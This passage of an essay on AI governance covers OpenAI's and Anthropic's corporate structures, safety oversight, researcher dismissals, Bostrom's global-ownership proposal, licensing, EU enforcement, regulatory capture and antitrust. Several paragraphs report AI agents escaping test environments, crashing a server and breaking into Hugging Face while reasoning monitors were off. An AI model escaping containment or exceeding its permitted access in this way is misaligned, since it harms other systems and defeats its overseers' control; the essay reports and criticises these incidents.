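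Europe built CERN and helped create the IAEA within a few years of each other, so governments can set up both a shared laboratory and an inspection agency. But skilled people are scarcer now, and a minister who has just announced a laboratory may think the AI problem has been dealt with. Inspection should probably come first because it costs less, it covers the companies that are already ahead, and an international AGI project would need it anyway to enforce its limit on outside training.

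The two institutions could help each other if the laboratory trained the inspectors. Inspectors need to know how to look for a hidden objective in a model or signs of a secret training run in a data center's records, and most people who know how now work for the companies they would inspect. A public laboratory a year or two behind the frontier could still give hundreds of scientists that experience and send some of them to inspect the laboratories that are ahead.

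## Private companies under public rules

Most of the laboratories that inspectors would visit belong to private companies. These companies work under laws and under rules they write for themselves, for instance about who elects the board or who can stop a release. A company can adopt its own rules quickly and tailor them to its work, but the people who wrote them may also be able to rewrite them. The value of these rules depends on who can remove the company's leaders, who can change the rules, and whether the company has kept them when doing so was expensive.

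OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. Under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose, and they need at least 2% of the shares (or $2 million worth, if the company is listed and that is less).

### OpenAI's charity and its company

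OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computers. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and capped investors' returns, initially at 100 times their investment.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, forcing the board to take him back (Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*). The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but the staff could have taken most of the company's value with them. As AI agents take over more of the research, staff who threaten to leave will have less power over both boards and chief executives.

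Investors disliked OpenAI's old structure. SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment in April 2025 conditional on replacing it, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. The company's first plan would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that mainly gave out grants. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware rejected this plan and insisted that the nonprofit stay in control.

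OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, so it could sell its whole 26% and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

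Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that the right to remove directors isn't exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director, though they couldn't choose the replacement.

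The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell most of its assets. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but the memorandum contains no explicit veto. The Foundation's board can also give up the Foundation's special shares.

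On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. These terms are unusually strong for a company that has to attract investors.

The weak point is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September. Altman, the company's chief executive, is on both boards, so he is part of the group that can replace the directors who supervise him. He also has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do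 business with OpenAI.

OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for easier terms if investors balked at its structure.

### The safety committee in 2026

The safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but notes that nobody has said publicly when or why the committee acted.

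The escape of OpenAI's agents that summer was a harder test. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking skills, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. The software that monitors agents' written reasoning wasn't running on those tests.

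Outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its authority covers model development as well as release, but it can't stop a test it doesn't know about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work. In August OpenAI announced new safeguards and slowed its training while it put them in place. That was sensible, but one would expect a working oversight committee to have demanded such safeguards in June.

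OpenAI's charter also promises that if a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, the company will stop competing with it and start helping it. In the racing model described earlier, a team that did this would have very little enmity. But OpenAI hasn't explained how it would recognize such a project or what it would do next, and a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to conclude that no rival qualifies.

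### Three dismissals

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By October 1, newspapers were reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details.

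The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said he heard he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' open letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to the company's safety bodies and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

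Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company has good reason to protect secrets, and an evaluator doesn't need to know all of them. But whatever OpenAI's motives were, other employees who deal with outside evaluators now know that the company decides afterwards what was acceptable to say.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects safety staff who report serious dangers to government officials or to managers able to act on them, but not staff who report to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. Extending the protection to reports made to approved evaluators would burden companies very little, and they could still forbid staff to share model weights or customers' data.

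### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders tried to avoid OpenAI's problems by designing a structure in advance. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who drafted it describe a group of outsiders who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 in order to sell shares to the public, adds a second center of power. It creates five classes of stock:

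| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything else | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
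| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They could replace most of the directors, who could then fire Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Public shareholders could not do this even if they all wanted to.

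Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the founders' single share works. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share follows the public's votes. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. The seven founders each have about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly 10% of the company, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Doing so would remove some of the financial temptation, which is an advantage, but they would still have a majority of the votes on almost everything outside the trust's control while owning about 2% of the company.

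It is less clear who could change the trust. In June, Gioino reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could abolish it. Fried thought this made the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them won't go too far. As a warning, he cites Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000, accepting independent directors it couldn't easily remove. In 2021 the directors tried to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee, and Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights.

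By October the balance seemed to have shifted toward insiders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people the trust is supposed to restrain can help overrule it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and considers it a good governance body but not focused on AI safety.

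Anthropic's trust has never publicly opposed the founders, so nobody knows whether it would. The company's refusal to drop its military restrictions showed that its leaders would risk a large loss for a principle. But they made that decision themselves, and the dispute did not test whether anyone could stop them from making a bad one.

### Restraint by example

Amodei argues that a careful company can also restrain its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few of these conversations, he reports, those companies become much more interested in those practices.

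This probably works for practices that demand little of a company, but slowing down demands much more. Mowshowitz read the October filing as meaning that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but wouldn't slow frontier development alone. A month later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since other companies would carry on and Anthropic would continue its smaller experiments. One company's restraint can set an example, but it delays dangerous capabilities very little unless the others follow.

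### Selling shares to the whole world

Nick Bostrom has proposed building on private ownership instead of replacing it. In Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he imagines one or more AGI companies with four features:

1. People, pension funds and governments all over the world could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.
2. Laws, treaties and public promises would make it hard for the host government to seize the company or tax it punitively.
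3. The company would have stronger internal oversight than a normal corporation, including a board that met more often.
4. The host government would regulate the company and could block unsafe products or stop development until it met safety standards.

Some of the protection against seizure would be physical. The company could place data centers in several countries, or build them to keep running only while enough governments sent regular coded messages. If nine governments held keys and the computers needed messages from four of them, governments could shut the computers down by staying silent, but only if at least six did so.

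Unlike a national Manhattan Project, Bostrom's model needs no huge public budget and divides power between a company and a government, each able to obstruct the other. Foreign governments would own part of the project, so they might be less desperate to race or sabotage it. A laboratory modeled on CERN would also need public money, and it would struggle to keep dangerous secrets with staff from all over the world. Only governments could be full owners of Intelsat, while Bostrom's model includes private investors. Bostrom thinks they would help protect the project, because powerful people in the host country would lose money if their government seized it. Company law also already exists, while a treaty organization takes years to set up.

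None of these advantages would stop a rival from starting another project. Intelsat had a Soviet competitor, Intersputnik. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several.

The main objection is that richer people can buy more shares. The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth, and someone with no savings can't buy any influence. Bostrom replies that a national project would be even more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of humanity, so a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else would score about 0.96. He estimates that world stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92.

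Bostrom's comparison works against a purely American project, but not against an alliance. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 760 million people, or 9.3% of the world's population. If they shared a project equally, it would score about 0.91, the same as Bostrom's figure for stocks. Bostrom adds that charities and governments could buy shares for the poor, and that taxes on the company would spread the gains further. Both are possible, though the poor would have no say in how a charity voted the shares it bought for them.

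People can also own shares without having any control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry a thousand, so one million founders' shares would outvote 900 million ordinary ones. He would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread, but Anthropic's filing shows that founders who design the shares may choose to keep control. Investors around the world may soon own much of the company and still be unable to overrule its founders.

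The wealthy investors who would defend the company against seizure by a greedy president would have the same reason to fight a strict safety law. Bostrom's plan therefore depends heavily on the government keeping its power to regulate, but he mostly leaves the details of that power to others.

### What the law can require

The mildest kind of law makes companies report what they are doing. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Reporting costs little and lets outsiders compare what companies promise with what they do. Such a law can also encourage companies to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework, separate from its voluntary one, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework omitted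 the voluntary one's commitment to stop developing a model that reached critical capabilities, and largely left out models that the company uses only internally.

Who chooses and pays outside testers matters a great deal. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that graded the bonds they sold, and the agencies gave their best grades to many bonds that later collapsed. AI companies could instead pay into a common fund, with a regulator assigning the testers.

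Under licensing, a company needs permission before it trains or sells a model, as drug companies need approval for a new medicine, and it has to show that the model is safe enough. Under a blocking power, the company may go ahead unless the government stops it, so the government has to show that the model is dangerous. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be for a new kind of AI, because licensing keeps an uncertain model off the market while a blocking power lets it go ahead.

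Licensing is safer if the regulator is competent and honest. But it gives the regulator more opportunities to favor friends, and a slow regulator can keep useful products from people who need them. A reasonable compromise would require licenses only for the few most capable models and leave developers of other models free to work unless a regulator finds a specific danger.

American authorities have mostly acted after something has gone wrong. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such investigations can punish and deter carelessness, but they are poorly suited to preventing an irreversible disaster.

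### Europe's powers and Anthropic's proposals

The European Union has gone further than the United States. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were not enough, and in November he outlined stronger ones for Congress. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill under consideration there.

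| | EU AI Act | Amodei's November outline | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Testing, audits and evaluators inside companies | Evaluators, who need no license |
| Stopping a model | Commission can restrict its access to the European market | Government can block risky training | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
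| Status | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Proposal | Anthropic says it will rewrite part of it |

The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate for a full year, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand, and losing European customers would hurt it much more than a fine.

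Europe's powers are weakest before a model reaches customers. On December 4, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission would open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because agents from both had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could keep a model out of Europe but would have no authority over the experiment in which it was most dangerous. It could also do little about a company that used its best model only for its own research.

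Amodei's outline covers that stage better. Evaluators with the same access as employees could see what a company was doing before it announced anything, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The outline also includes a speed limit, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the next model needs 360 days of work at the speed of unaided people. If the current model makes research twice as fast and a new one makes it three times as fast, the work would take 120 days if the company used the new one immediately. With a 90-day wait, the company would do 180 days' worth of work with the old model and finish the rest with the new one in 60 days, for a total of 150, a delay of only 30 days. But if the old model triples the speed and the new one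 makes it ten times as fast, the wait stretches the work from 36 days to 99. The rule would therefore do roughly what a speed limit should, causing little delay in ordinary times and slowing a runaway company considerably.

The October draft set a much higher bar for government action. By the time a catastrophic risk is imminent, it is often too late to do much about it, and most of the evidence would come from the company. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would change. The contrast with the November outline could mean that Amodei changed his mind, or that a company asks for more in an essay than in a bill that Congress might pass.

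### Do rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was normal, because a company gains a lot from a favorable rule while each customer loses too little to fight it.

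Rules can unintentionally favor large firms. A $20 million safety test costs 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by applying the expensive rules only above a high threshold of computing power or ability. Training one frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of testing would exclude very few companies that could afford to build one.

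Smaller firms have a stronger complaint about a slowdown. Critics quoted by NPR worry that it could consolidate the power of the biggest laboratories just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The effect would depend on which companies had to stop. If only the leaders stopped for three months, a company three months behind would draw level. If everyone stopped, the order would stay the same, and the leaders could keep selling the best products and use the income to buy more computers. A rule that applied only to models more advanced than today's best would let followers keep working until they reached that level, which would weaken the leaders' position.

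Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition encourages carelessness but objects to Amodei's role. When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doesn't think an industry should police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic also responded coolly to the November proposals.

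In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it asks for regulation. His motives are hard to judge, but his proposals are easier. Embedded evaluators and a speed limit would burden Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, since the company with the best model has the most to lose from waiting to use it. The October draft is more suspicious, though it doesn't fit the usual pattern of a market leader trying to keep out competitors. Such a company would ask for licenses and burdensome rules. The draft instead proposed a weak regulator and fewer state laws, which would make things easier for nearly every company in the industry and leave the public less protected.

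Congress can take advice from a company on technical questions without letting the company write the law, as long as legislators also have independent experts to consult.

### The law against slowing down together

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down, even if every one of them would rather do so than race. An agreement to improve products more slowly harms customers in much the same way as an agreement to raise prices. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

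The companies can reply that several people endorsing an idea doesn't amount to an agreement. Antitrust law generally allows rivals to behave alike if each decides for itself. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), it has also allowed them to jointly ask the government for a law, even one that reduces competition. Asking Congress to slow everybody down is therefore much safer than privately agreeing to slow down.

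Safety would be a weak defense for a private agreement between AI companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A judge could reject AI companies' safety arguments on the same grounds, even if those arguments were good.

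Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that companies needn't wait for one to work on safety. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce found that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That caution seems right, because although companies should be able to tell each other about an escaped model or a new attack without fearing a lawsuit, a broad exemption would also let them fix prices or divide up customers in the name of safety.

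A law that limited the pace of AI development equally for every developer would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. It would also let legislators whom voters can remove decide that pace, and no class of shares at OpenAI or Anthropic gives legislators that power.
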